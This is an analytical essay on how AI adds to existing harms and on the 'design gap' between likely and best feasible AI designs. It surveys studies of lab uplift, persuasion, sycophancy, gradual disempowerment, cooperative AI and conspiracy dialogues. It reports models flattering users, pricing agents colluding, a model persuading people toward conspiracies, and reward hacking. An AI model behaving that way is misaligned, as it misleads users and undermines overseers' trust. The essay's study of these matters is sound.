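AI could add harm by giving people abilities they used to lack. The expected harm from a dangerous skill depends on how many people try to use it, how likely each is to succeed, and how much damage each success does. AI could make success more likely and might tempt more people to try.

Biology is the most prominent example, because AI models do very well on written tests of laboratory knowledge. But those tests don't show whether a beginner with a model can do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested this directly. In the study, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resembled producing a virus. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials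 from a list that included irrelevant ones.

The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chat assistants) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the usual safety filters switched off. Four people (5.2%) in the LLM group and five (6.6%) in the internet group completed the three core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

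The LLM group did slightly better on the other results, with a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the LLM group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the other group, a gap just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The LLM group also succeeded about six days sooner. In a pooled analysis of the tasks that they had not planned, Hong and colleagues estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a moderate drop in the chance of success to more than a doubling.

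The models may still have made a difference. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the LLM group to finish the core tasks, but so few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. However, the upper end of the interval makes a very large average benefit from these models unlikely.

Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners gain less from LLMs than test scores imply because they can't tell when a model is wrong. The models often gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks. Both the group with LLMs and the group without them named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the first group came to see LLMs as less useful, while the second grew more convinced that LLMs would have helped.

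Internet access is the right H(0) for this trial because someone without an LLM can still use a search engine. A written test of the model alone has no such baseline. But the trial measured only how likely people were to succeed at separate tasks. It did not cover obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory or combining the steps, and it could not measure how many people would try. Its models also date from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn that the result may not be a good estimate of the worst case, partly because newer systems make fewer errors and users are getting better at using them.

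A small ratio could still matter here. If a catastrophe would cause harm of 10 million on the scale used in the fraud example and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, raising that chance by a factor of 1.4 adds an expected harm of 400, far more than AI adds to fraud. But the 1 in 10,000 figure is invented, and a laboratory trial can't provide the real one.

### Lower cost and greater scale

AI can also make harm profitable by making it cheaper. If one scam conversation in a thousand brings in £500, each is worth 50p on average. A fraudster who has to pay a worker £2 for each conversation would lose money, so he won't start. If software that is no better than the worker can hold each conversation for 2p, he will start as many as he can, and the harm will rise.

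If the software is also more persuasive than people, the harm could rise further. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the first three experiments, each of these people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human for a median of 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

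The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points relative to the control group, and AI shifted it by 4.6 points more than they did. Professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations, shifted opinion by 6.9 points, and AI shifted it by 5.9 points more. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it.

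AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and started almost at once, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Across all the human and AI groups, making more claims was associated with being more persuasive, whether or not the claims were true. Whether people thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was false.

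The experiments support only part of Dai's worry that AI could corrupt people's values with persuasive but wrong arguments. Listeners were poor at spotting falsehoods, as he would expect. But the AI seemed to persuade them without exploiting any hidden flaw in their minds, beyond a tendency to be moved by a large number of claims. The experiments also measured views about policy rather than basic values.

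The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting people give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with an AI or a canvasser. AI raised the average gift by about 21p relative to the control group, and the canvassers raised it by about 7p.

The effects largely faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months after the political conversations. Among those who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to too little to detect. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

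How much AI adds to persuasion depends on what would have happened without it. If a campaign replaces a canvasser with an AI, the extra shift in opinion is the 5.9 points by which AI beat the canvassers. If it uses AI to reach someone whom no canvasser would have contacted, the extra shift is the full 12.8 points relative to the control group. Cheaper persuasion makes the second case more common, so the fall in cost may matter more than the gain in skill. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise say that the net effect on society depends on how often AI persuasion replaces other persuasion and how often it adds to it.

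A shift in opinion is also not harmful in itself. Save the Children, for example, presumably welcomed the extra money. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that cheap persuasion could help small charities compete with richer rivals, and could leave citizens better informed if AI is more accurate than the political advertising they would otherwise see. It could also concentrate influence in whoever has the best models, or in the companies that decide which positions their models will argue for. The experiments are strong evidence that AI can persuade people, at least paid volunteers who agree to a long text conversation with a stranger. They do not show how much harm this ability has added outside the experiments, or whether its net effect is harmful.

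### Flattery and the missing comparison

Flattery is another old problem that AI may worsen. People have always liked being told they are right, and an AI assistant can tell them so at any hour. Its developers also have a commercial reason to allow this.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first measured how much chat assistants flatter users. They gave 11 models general requests for advice, and the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more than human advisers did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's voters had judged every one of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases.

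Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments. In one, 804 participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read an AI reply that either supported or criticised their behaviour. Those who read the supportive reply rated themselves about two points more in the right on a seven-point scale. In the other, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI for eight rounds. Those who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the AI more, thought its answers were better, and were more willing to use it again.

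These careful experiments compare a flattering AI with a less flattering one, so they estimate the difference between two values of H(d) without measuring H(0). Suppose that people rate themselves at 5 after talking to the flatterer and at 4 after talking to the candid assistant. If they would have reached 4.5 without AI, the flatterer has made their judgement worse and the candid assistant has improved it. If they would have called a loyal friend and reached 5 anyway, the flatterer has not made their judgement worse. The experiments are consistent with both possibilities, so they provide better evidence about the design gap (between the AI likely to be built and the best feasible one) than about added harm.

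The Reddit comparison supplies some of the missing baseline, since it involves human advice. But people who publish a quarrel for strangers to judge are asking for an unusually blunt opinion. The researchers also selected only posts on which the voters had found against the writer, which fixed the human approval rate at zero. To measure added harm, a study would need a comparison group who dealt with their conflicts as they normally would, and would need to check whether people actually apologised. Cheng and colleagues measured only people's stated intentions after one conversation.

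### Change that outpaces institutions

Societies usually adapt to a harmful technology. People came to recognise spam, and banks learned to block common scams. Suppose banks take three years to work out how to stop each new kind of fraud. If a new kind appears every ten years, fraud is under control most of the time. If AI helps criminals invent one every year, banks will always be fighting three kinds at once, and fraud will cost three times as much as a single kind does, even if no new kind is worse than the old ones.

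In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect AI to produce subtler versions of familiar dangers, such as propaganda bots and addictive media, faster than people can develop cultural "antibodies" to them. They also expect regulation to lag. Employing a person involves minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes, but in early 2025 Kulveit and colleagues saw few equivalent costs for firms that used AI instead. This difference gives firms a reason to replace workers even where the AI is no better.

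AI could plausibly worsen a problem by speeding up the people who cause it, but this is hard to measure because AI may also speed up the defence. A bank, for example, can use AI to recognise a new scam within days. The net effect depends on which side speeds up more, and it may differ between fraud and addictive products. Banks lose money to fraud and respond quickly, while the company that could fix an addictive product profits from it.

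### Institutions that no longer need people

Governments, markets and cultures have often treated people badly. In their main argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues claim that the damage has been limited because these institutions could not run without people, and that AI could remove this limit. On this view, AI could make the damage worse without creating any new motive for harming people.

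Firms need workers, and workers spend their wages on things they want. Wages have made up about 60% of the US economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI does most of the work, wages will shrink, and firms will have less reason to produce what ordinary people need. Strikes and boycotts will also become less effective.

The spread of harmful ideas has had a similar limit, because an ideology that ruined its believers tended to disappear when their community lost out to others. But if AI systems can create ideas and pass them on, an idea could spread even while it harmed every human who held it.

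A government that depends on its citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers has a reason to educate them and give them some say. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, but automated security forces might not. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that relies on AI instead of its citizens to one that lives on oil revenue, whose government can give citizens less attention because it doesn't depend on taxing them. Norway suggests a limit to this argument. It was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so established institutions can survive when a government becomes at least somewhat less dependent on its citizens.

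Kulveit and colleagues also argue that one institution may fail to protect people from another. If machines take the jobs, the state could tax the machines' owners and pay everyone an income. But citizens would then rely on the state for money when it no longer needed their taxes, so the government might stop serving their interests, as the economy had.

Disempowerment by AI can be relative or absolute. In the relative form, people may be richer than ever but make few of the decisions that matter. In the absolute form, they struggle to get food or other necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Even the relative form might count as an existential catastrophe if people could never regain control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that disempowerment is permanent only if people lose both their influence and any realistic means of getting it back. More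 automation alone doesn't meet this condition, since people delegate decisions all the time and keep the power to change the rules.

#### Whether people would really lose control

The most detailed criticism is in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which its author calls very rough notes. The critic accepts that wages may disappear but points out that somebody will still own the machines. Unless AI systems own property, the income goes to human owners, and if AI systems do earn money, governments can tax it. The critic agrees that this could make a small group extremely powerful, but sees little reason to think that *everyone* would lose power. A few dozen people might run the leading governments and AI companies. If their AI is honest and capable, it will warn them that they are about to lose control, and they are few enough to reach an agreement.

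The critic therefore thinks that the convincing versions of the argument either require some form of misalignment or end with a few people holding power. The critic considered scenarios in which alignment succeeds and all humans still lose power about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. But the notes also include a scenario that the critic found more convincing than expected, in which AI systems are somewhat misaligned but do not seek power. Companies benefit from using them anyway, and people come to believe things that justify their use and to prefer assistants that play down the danger.

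In a discussion of *the risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's authors said that even if everyone had a fully aligned AI representative, they might fail to solve collective problems. If several small states in an arms race all had brilliant AI diplomats, the diplomats might make peace, or they might find more sophisticated ways to threaten each other. He was not certain which. He thought the answer depended on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone becomes more intelligent, and nobody yet has the evidence to settle that.

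Voting might provide another safeguard. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, argues that people will keep the power to vote, choose representatives and regulate AI, and that governments can redistribute the gains from automation. Kulveit and colleagues don't deny that elections may continue, but they worry that politicians will rely on AI to write and interpret laws that few people understand, and that a government that no longer needs its citizens will lose little by ignoring them. Voting could therefore stop protecting citizens, but they would still have the vote while these changes were under way and could use it to slow them down.

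In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues more broadly that gradual scenarios include the processes that make things worse but leave out those that would slow or reverse them, such as people organising when they notice that they are losing jobs and influence. This is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss whether the state, the market and culture would keep each other in check. But they mainly describe how these checks could fail, and don't estimate how strong they are.

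Jedlička still expects serious social conflict, possibly before very advanced AI exists, because people will react to what they think is coming. He compares this to a bank run, in which a sound bank fails because its customers believe it will. Such reactions belong in H(d) too. A popular revolt against automation might preserve human control but also cause a great deal of suffering.

*Gradual Disempowerment* identifies a plausible way for AI to add an enormous amount of harm, but it doesn't measure that harm. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures researchers could track, such as the share of national income that goes to AI rather than labour or capital, the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes, and the proportion of widely consumed culture that people create. These measures would show whether institutions were coming to depend less on people, but researchers would still have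 to show that the institutions then treated people worse.

### Harms that make a catastrophe more likely

A social harm may matter beyond its direct effects because it is a risk factor, something that makes a larger disaster more likely. Suppose that AI-assisted deception does 60 units of direct harm and also damages public trust, leaving a country slightly worse at handling a pandemic or an international crisis. If this raises by 1 in 100,000 the chance of a catastrophe that would do 10 million units of harm, it adds 100 units of expected harm. The indirect harm is larger than the direct harm, although no victim of the deception would notice it.

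Jedlička describes a scenario of this kind by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. In it, manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and rights violations each do limited damage at first. They gradually weaken the institutions a society needs to recover from shocks, until a chain of events causes an irreversible collapse. The automated companies in *TASRA* followed a similar path from ordinary commercial harms to disaster.

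If this reasoning is right, it weakens the division between people who study present harms and people who study extinction. Someone who cares only about the worst outcomes would still have a reason to care about disinformation. But the strength of that reason depends on the 1 in 100,000, which is also an invented number. If a catastrophe is large enough, almost any social harm can look important once we assume it makes the catastrophe a tiny bit more likely. Anyone who uses the argument therefore needs to explain how the harm would lead to the catastrophe and why people would fail to step in. Jedlička's objection also applies here. A scandal about an automated system can weaken trust in government, but it can also lead to a law that prevents another scandal.

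## When AI design could reduce a problem that AI did not cause

Suppose that failed negotiations, such as those that lead to strikes or leave treaties unsigned, cost a country 100 a year. (These figures are invented, like the earlier ones for fraud.) Negotiators on every side start using the AI assistants that companies are likely to build. The assistants help them draft offers but also help them bluff, and the two effects cancel out, so failed negotiations still cost 100. Because AI has added no harm, someone looking only for problems that AI worsens would overlook this one. But suppose developers could instead build an assistant that both sides trusted to find terms they could each accept, and that this would reduce the cost to 70. By building the usual assistant, developers leave the country 30 a year worse off than it could have been.

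We can call that 30 the design gap:

H(d) − H(d*).

Here d is the design that developers are likely to build, and d* is the feasible design that would reduce the problem most. The design gap is related to the added harm in a simple way:

H(d) − H(d*) = [H(d) − H(0)] + [H(0) − H(d*)].

The first bracket is the harm that AI adds. The second is the harm that the best AI would remove from the problem as it stood before AI. Someone who thinks AI safety should cover only the problems that AI worsens can accept responsibility for the first bracket, so the dispute is about the second.

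| Problem | Without AI | Likely AI | Best feasible AI | Added harm | Design gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed negotiations | 100 | 100 | 70 | 0 | 30 |
| Fraud, if the best assistants refuse to write scams | 100 | 160 | 130 | 60 | 30 |
| Fraud, if the best assistants also warn victims | 100 | 160 | 90 | 60 | 70 |
| Wrong doses of medicine | 100 | 80 | 50 | −20 | 30 |

If refusing to write scams is the best that assistants can do, half of the harm that AI adds to fraud will remain whatever developers build, and banks and the police will have to deal with it. If assistants can also warn victims, good design would prevent more harm from fraud than AI adds. In the last row, AI has already made wrong doses less common, so nobody could reasonably blame it for them, but developers could still prevent more of them.

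The size of the gap depends heavily on which designs count as feasible. If we count only the designs that companies would choose anyway, d* is the same as d and the gap is always zero. If we count every imaginable design, the gap is almost as large as the problem. A sensible definition would include designs that developers could build with methods that exist or are close to existing, at a cost that a company or a regulator might accept. It would exclude designs that reduce one problem by worsening others. For example, an assistant that refused to discuss money would not write scams, but it also could not help people work out whether they had received one.

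The design gap is easier to measure than added harm because researchers can randomly assign people to one of two assistants, as Cheng and colleagues did. Researchers still have to predict how companies will design their assistants.

### Designing AI and using AI

This ground for inclusion covers designing AI, such as training a model to admit when it doesn't know something, but not just using it, such as asking an ordinary chat model to plan a hospital's staff rota. If any use of AI counted, the field would have to include every task AI helps with, which is the main complaint against this ground.

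Checking whether someone has changed the model itself doesn't reliably show whether they have changed an AI's design or only used it for a task. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its old rotas, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. This changes the model's internal numbers, but the hospital has only planned its rota more efficiently. A developer might add a standing instruction, placed before every conversation, that tells the assistant to question unusual doses of medicine. This leaves the internal numbers alone but changes how the assistant responds to every parent who asks about a dose.

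A better test is whether the problem would shrink even if nobody set out to use AI against it. Parents who consult a more careful assistant make fewer mistakes even if they didn't choose it for that reason, but a hospital's rota doesn't improve until the hospital decides to improve it. On this reading, design means changing how AI behaves by default for people who use it for some other purpose. Fine-tuning counts as design when a developer does it to a general product, but usually not when a customer does it for one job.

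Purpose-built tools are harder to classify as design or use. An engineer who builds a program to mediate disputes designs every part of it, but the program helps only the people who choose to use it. It would count more clearly as design if its methods became part of general assistants or set a standard that other systems had to follow. For example, a shared procedure that let rival firms' AI agents check each other's promises would affect every deal those agents made. The difference between design and use is therefore a matter of degree, and much of the research that people defend on the ground that AI design could help is closer to use.

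### Systemic safety

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) divides machine learning (ML) safety into four problems. Three are making systems that withstand unusual or hostile inputs, monitoring systems for hazards, and aligning them. The fourth, "systemic safety", is using ML to reduce dangers in a system's surroundings that could cause the system to fail or let someone misdirect it.

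Their clearer example is cybersecurity. AI systems run alongside ordinary software, so an attacker who finds a flaw in that software could take control of even a well-aligned system. Developers may also need secure computers to keep a dangerous model private. Insecure software is much older than modern AI, but Hendrycks and colleagues proposed training models to repair insecure code and detect attacks. Their second reason was that machine learning might make attacks cheaper, faster and stealthier, and let people without specialised skills carry them out. Cybersecurity would therefore qualify as a problem that AI worsens, even if the field rejected problems that AI design could reduce but AI did not cause or worsen.

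Their other example is poor decision-making by institutions. They proposed using machine learning to forecast events and the effects of decisions, and to raise important considerations that the people in charge might have missed. They called this approach speculative but included it because institutions may one day direct the most powerful AI systems, so poor judgement by a ministry or a military command could cause AI disasters. They suggested that other examples might include tools for auditing AI companies or for helping people cooperate.

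This ground is narrower than the design gap because it requires the problem to affect AI in return. A model that predicted floods could save many lives without making any AI system safer, so flooding would not count. But the requirement is still rather loose, because almost anything that makes governments calmer, richer or better informed could improve how they handle AI, and Hendrycks and colleagues gave no rule for how strong the connection has to be. They did write that the dangers should be ones that may "decisively" cause AI systems to fail or be misdirected. If we take that word seriously, it excludes most general improvements to society.

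Some of their other proposals are better examples of design in the strict sense. One is to calibrate models so that their stated confidence matches how often they are right. When a perfectly calibrated model gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains on 70% of those occasions. People trusted overconfident advisers long before computers, and a calibrated assistant would give them less reason to do so on any topic. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggested that recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos people see, could be designed to improve users' wellbeing instead of increasing the time they spend watching.

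They came closest to Dai's concerns when they discussed what they called value clarification. They expected future events to force people to confront unsettled moral questions, such as what to do if many people spend most of their time talking to compelling chatbots. They wanted AI that could reason about values at an expert level and find flaws in the goals people had written for other systems. Researchers could begin with a system that does well in the philosophy olympiad, a competition for school students, or train a model on past philosophy papers to predict which later ones will have the most impact.

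The second of these suggestions shows how hard it is to specify good judgement as a target. A paper may influence philosophers because it is right, but also because it is provocative or its author is famous. A model could get very good at predicting influence by learning what is fashionable among philosophers. That would be a form of reward hacking, which Hendrycks and colleagues discuss at length elsewhere in the paper.

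### Cooperative AI

Failed negotiations are one of many problems in which people struggle to reach an arrangement that could benefit everyone. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed a research programme on such problems. Most AI research until then had tried to make individual systems more intelligent, whereas this programme would study and improve the ability of groups to solve problems together. That could mean building AI agents that cooperate well, building tools that help people cooperate, or using ideas from AI research to understand cooperation.

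In one of their small examples, a car is trying to cross several lanes of busy traffic. Another driver would make room if she knew the car would keep moving and not settle in front of her. If the car can't make a believable promise to do so, both drivers may lose. The problem is a lack of commitment, since the two drivers already understand each other and could communicate with a signal.

Their large example is preparing for pandemics. Covid-19 had by then killed millions of people and, on the estimates they cite, cost tens of trillions of dollars. They thought the world still struggled to prepare, partly because of four difficulties with cooperation:

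- **Understanding.** Governments have to agree on a fair way to share the cost, although they face different risks and some can pay much more than others.
- **Communication.** They have to tell each other about outbreaks and about weaknesses in their health systems, which are sensitive subjects.
- **Commitment.** A government that promised to share medical supplies will be under great pressure to keep them once its own citizens are ill.
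- **Institutions.** Someone has to build international bodies that are competent and that governments regard as legitimate.

AI caused none of these difficulties. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledged that cooperative AI would not start with global problems, but used them to show how valuable better cooperation might be. That potential value is not evidence of how much AI could contribute. For example, a translation program may help two health ministers understand each other, but it won't stop either of them from hoarding vaccines.

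Dafoe and colleagues also did not present their programme as part of AI safety. They listed safety, fairness, interpretability and robustness as goals that researchers already emphasised, and recommended adding cooperation to the list. They wanted a technically precise scope because they feared that "cooperative AI" would otherwise become a vague term that also covered related concepts, including aligned and trustworthy AI.

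Later work brought the subject closer to safety by focusing on harm from the AI agents themselves. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes three ways groups of agents can fail. Agents with the same goals may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents may cooperate when people would prefer them not to, as when pricing programs collude to overcharge customers. The report also examines seven factors that make such failures more likely, including unequal information, difficulty in making commitments, and selection pressures that favour some kinds of agent over others. It criticises most surveys of AI risk for dealing with single systems.

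When AI agents quarrel or collude, AI causes the resulting harm, so research on preventing it belongs to AI safety without relying on the design gap. The same research may also help with older problems. If researchers find a way for two companies' AI agents to verify each other's promises, two governments may be able to use it to monitor a ceasefire. Research meant only to help people cooperate with each other is harder to include. It has to rely on the more contested design-gap argument, unless one can show, as systemic safety requires, that human cooperation will determine how people handle AI.

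### Experiments on reasoning and agreement

A similar programme focuses on AI tools that help people reason and coordinate. In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) argued that some applications of AI could help humanity survive the dangers created by other applications. They described tools for forecasting and judging evidence, for negotiating and verifying agreements, and for addressing particular risks, such as by detecting new diseases. They thought people could get such tools sooner by collecting the right data or removing obstacles to adoption. In 2026 Forethought published more concrete design sketches, including one for a tool that flags sentences likely to persuade readers by misleading them.

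These are proposals, but researchers have run experiments on two closely related uses of AI. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues With AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each person described the theory and the evidence for it in their own words, rated their belief from 0 to 100, and had a three-round conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers had instructed to argue against the theory. A control group talked with the AI about something unrelated. The conversations reduced belief by about 20% on average, which would take someone from 80 to 64, and the effect had not faded two months later. About a quarter of the believers ended up below the midpoint. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and found one misleading and none false.

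The experiment is good reason to think that evidence can change such beliefs, at least among people willing to join a paid study and discuss their theory with a machine. Many psychologists had thought it could not, because the beliefs met emotional needs. The experiment compared an argument with no argument, so it doesn't show whether the AI did better than a patient, well-informed friend would have. It also tested a use of AI rather than a new design, since the researchers had an existing model argue against people's false beliefs, which believers seldom ask an AI to do.

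In *Dialogues With Large Language Models Reduce Conspiracy Beliefs Even When the AI Is Perceived as Human* (2025), Boissin, Costello and colleagues tested whether people had been persuaded because they thought a machine was neutral. They told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to a human expert. Those conversations worked about as well as the others, so the content of the arguments seems to matter more than who people think is making them. This fits the persuasion experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, in which AI's advantage came largely from how many claims it could make.

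If the arguments are what change people's minds, we should ask whether they have to be good ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies*. In three experiments, 2,724 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. The researchers told it to argue against the theory in some conversations and for it in others. A version without safeguards raised belief as effectively as it lowered it, and the standard version produced very similar results. People rated the AI more favourably when it promoted the theory than when it argued against it. A later conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the increase in belief.

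The same experiments provide some of the best evidence for a design gap. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. They compared results for only one model and one aim, but any developer could add that single instruction. It can't close the whole gap, because a propagandist who controls his own model would leave it out. It could still protect people who ask an ordinary assistant about a rumour and get one that tends to agree with users.

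The other experiment concerned group agreement. *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of small groups in the United Kingdom wrote down their opinions on divisive political questions. A language model drafted several statements the group might endorse, a second model predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule combined the predicted rankings to pick a winner. The members then criticised the winning statement, and the system revised it.

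Across the project, which involved 5,734 people, participants preferred the AI's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. This is a modest advantage, since the figure would have been 50% if the statements were equally good. The human mediators were other participants, and an experienced professional might have done better. Participants also tended to be less divided after the process. The AI's more important advantage is probably scale, since a city could run thousands of such groups at once but could not hire thousands of mediators.

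These groups had much less at stake than most negotiators. Members could endorse a statement about the voting age without giving anything up, whereas a union that accepts a pay offer gives up the chance of a better one. Dafoe and colleagues had warned that, besides studying people with a common interest, researchers would need to study mixed motives, where trust, deception and commitment become problems. The Habermas Machine mostly helps with understanding and communication. Its results make it reasonable to think that an AI mediator could reduce the losses from failed negotiations from 100 to something lower, but we can't tell from them whether that would be 70 or 99.

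### Differential progress

Dangerous and protective kinds of progress may race each other, which is another reason to care about what AI is designed to be good at. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, describes the idea as slowing the development of dangerous technologies and accelerating those that make people safer. He traces the term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Nielsen had earlier recast the alignment problem as getting a liberal society's values and institutions, including its markets, to favour the safer technologies.

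Dai's list of the main sources of AI risk includes a version of this, AI that accelerates intellectual progress in the wrong direction. He had used a toy example to explain how even an aligned AI could do this. In the example, a world that has not invented nuclear weapons builds an AI that is extremely good at developing them and only a little better than people at everything else. More than one country has access to it. Everyone would prefer that nobody had nuclear weapons, but each country has reason to fear that another will build them first, so the AI makes the world worse even though it does what its users want.

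An example with invented numbers shows why the balance between skills matters. Suppose physicists working without AI would need 10 years to develop the weapon, while other researchers would need 8 years to develop reliable ways to inspect for it.

| | Years until the weapon | Years until inspection works |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10 | 8 |
| AI that speeds up weapons work 5 times and inspection work 1.25 times | 2 | 6.4 |
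| AI that speeds up both kinds of work 4 times | 2.5 | 2 |

Without AI, governments can inspect for the weapon two years before it exists, which gives them some chance of agreeing a ban. With the lopsided AI, the weapon arrives more than four years before anyone can check who has it. The balanced AI helps both kinds of research equally and preserves the original order, but it shortens the margin to six months, which is too little if governments need a year to negotiate. An AI designed to protect people in this case would have to favour inspection research.

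Dai was comparing the world with an aligned AI to the world with no AI. He pointed out that the same AI could still make things better than they would be with only unaligned AI, so his argument is consistent with alignment being valuable.

He also suspected that several approaches to alignment would tilt progress in a bad direction, and he explained why using the polynomial hierarchy, which computer scientists use to rank some problems. Problems near the bottom have proposed answers that are quick to check. A large sudoku may take a long time to solve, but anyone can quickly confirm that a finished grid is correct. Problems higher up need an answer that survives every possible reply. To show that a chess move is good, for example, a player needs a response to each countermove, and then to each countermove after that.

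Training methods that rely on people judging an AI's work do best when the work is easy to judge. People can easily tell whether a bomb explodes or a program runs, but a philosophical argument may look convincing until someone thinks of an objection ten years later. Dai worried that good kinds of progress, such as progress in philosophy, are unusually hard to judge or can't be judged this way at all. If so, AI would speed up progress in weapons, software and advertising much more than progress in wisdom.

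The comparison with the hierarchy is only an analogy, since nobody has shown where philosophy would belong in it. It also doesn't divide good research from bad very neatly. Vaccine trials and tests of a program's security give fairly clear answers, so AI should speed up some protective work a great deal. But Dai's concern is plausible for the subjects he cares about most, because people can't reward an AI for being right about ethics if they can't tell when it is.

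A reader asked Dai whether an AI that lacked the skills to develop a weapon would continue to lack them, since an AI that does what its user wants could acquire those skills if the user wanted the weapon. Dai agreed that this was a problem. He suggested an AI especially good at coordinating with other AIs, so that they could agree not to build nuclear weapons before anyone created an AI that made such weapons easy to develop. But he wasn't sure the agreement would hold if an AI's user could override it. He thought that if nothing else worked, people might have to stop developing AI.

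### Objections to building protective tools

Protective tools can also be used to cause harm. A model that can talk people out of conspiracy theories can also talk them into new ones, and a program that finds software flaws so they can be repaired can also help an attacker find them. Dafoe and colleagues noted that people who cooperate well can use this ability to exclude others, and that some cooperative abilities are closely related to coercive ones. For example, a government that can prove it will keep a promise of peace can probably also prove it will carry out a threat.

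Better information can do harm even when no one intends it. Two farmers who each have a small chance of losing their crop can agree in advance that if one loses hers, the other will help. If an AI gives one of them a perfect forecast before they agree, she will want the deal only when she expects to lose her crop. The other farmer, knowing this, will refuse, so a tool meant to help people plan prevents an agreement that would have protected them both.

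The reply is that tools differ in how much they help each side, and developers can choose among them. Hendrycks and colleagues recommended that researchers concentrate on clearly defensive methods, because attack and defence may diverge as AI improves. A program that repairs code automatically mostly helps the code's owner. An instruction to use only accurate information hinders someone arguing against the truth much more than someone arguing for it. Choosing tools this way works less well for commitment and bargaining, where it may be impossible to help with promises without also helping with threats. The objection is a good reason to test each tool for misuse before releasing it, but it doesn't count against protective tools in general.

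Another worry is that protective tools will speed up AI progress. A government that relies on AI forecasts becomes a customer, which attracts investment in AI. Better methods for judging evidence might also help AI researchers. If AI progress is the main danger, speeding it up could do more harm than the tools prevent.

Defenders can answer that companies already have very strong reasons to make AI useful, so a few public-interest tools will add little to that incentive. But if companies would build a tool anyway, a charity or government that pays for it may only save a company money. The strongest candidates are therefore tools that reduce harm but that few people would buy, such as a system for verifying that a rival state is keeping to a treaty. A general improvement in reasoning ability is a much weaker candidate, since every AI company is working on it. Hendrycks and colleagues chose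 their topics partly in this way, focusing on cases where more capable AI could be expected to be less safe, or where safety problems would otherwise get harder.

Some people would prefer to wait because they expect later AI to do the work better. A future model might need only an afternoon to build a mediator that takes a team three years today. Christiano expected something similar for research on good deliberation, though he also thought a lot of damage could happen first. In the table above, waiting is harmless if the protective tool still arrives before the danger. It is a serious mistake if the same new model makes both possible at the same time, because people usually need longer to adopt an institution than to misuse a program.

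Hendrycks and colleagues gave two other reasons for starting safety work early. First, according to a report they cited for the US Department of Defense, about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in its development. Second, they pointed to the internet, which was designed with neither safety nor security in mind. Engineers have spent decades patching it. The comparison fits AI models only partly, because developers replace their models far more often than anyone replaces the internet. It fits better where many systems depend on a common standard, such as the procedure AI agents use to make binding agreements.

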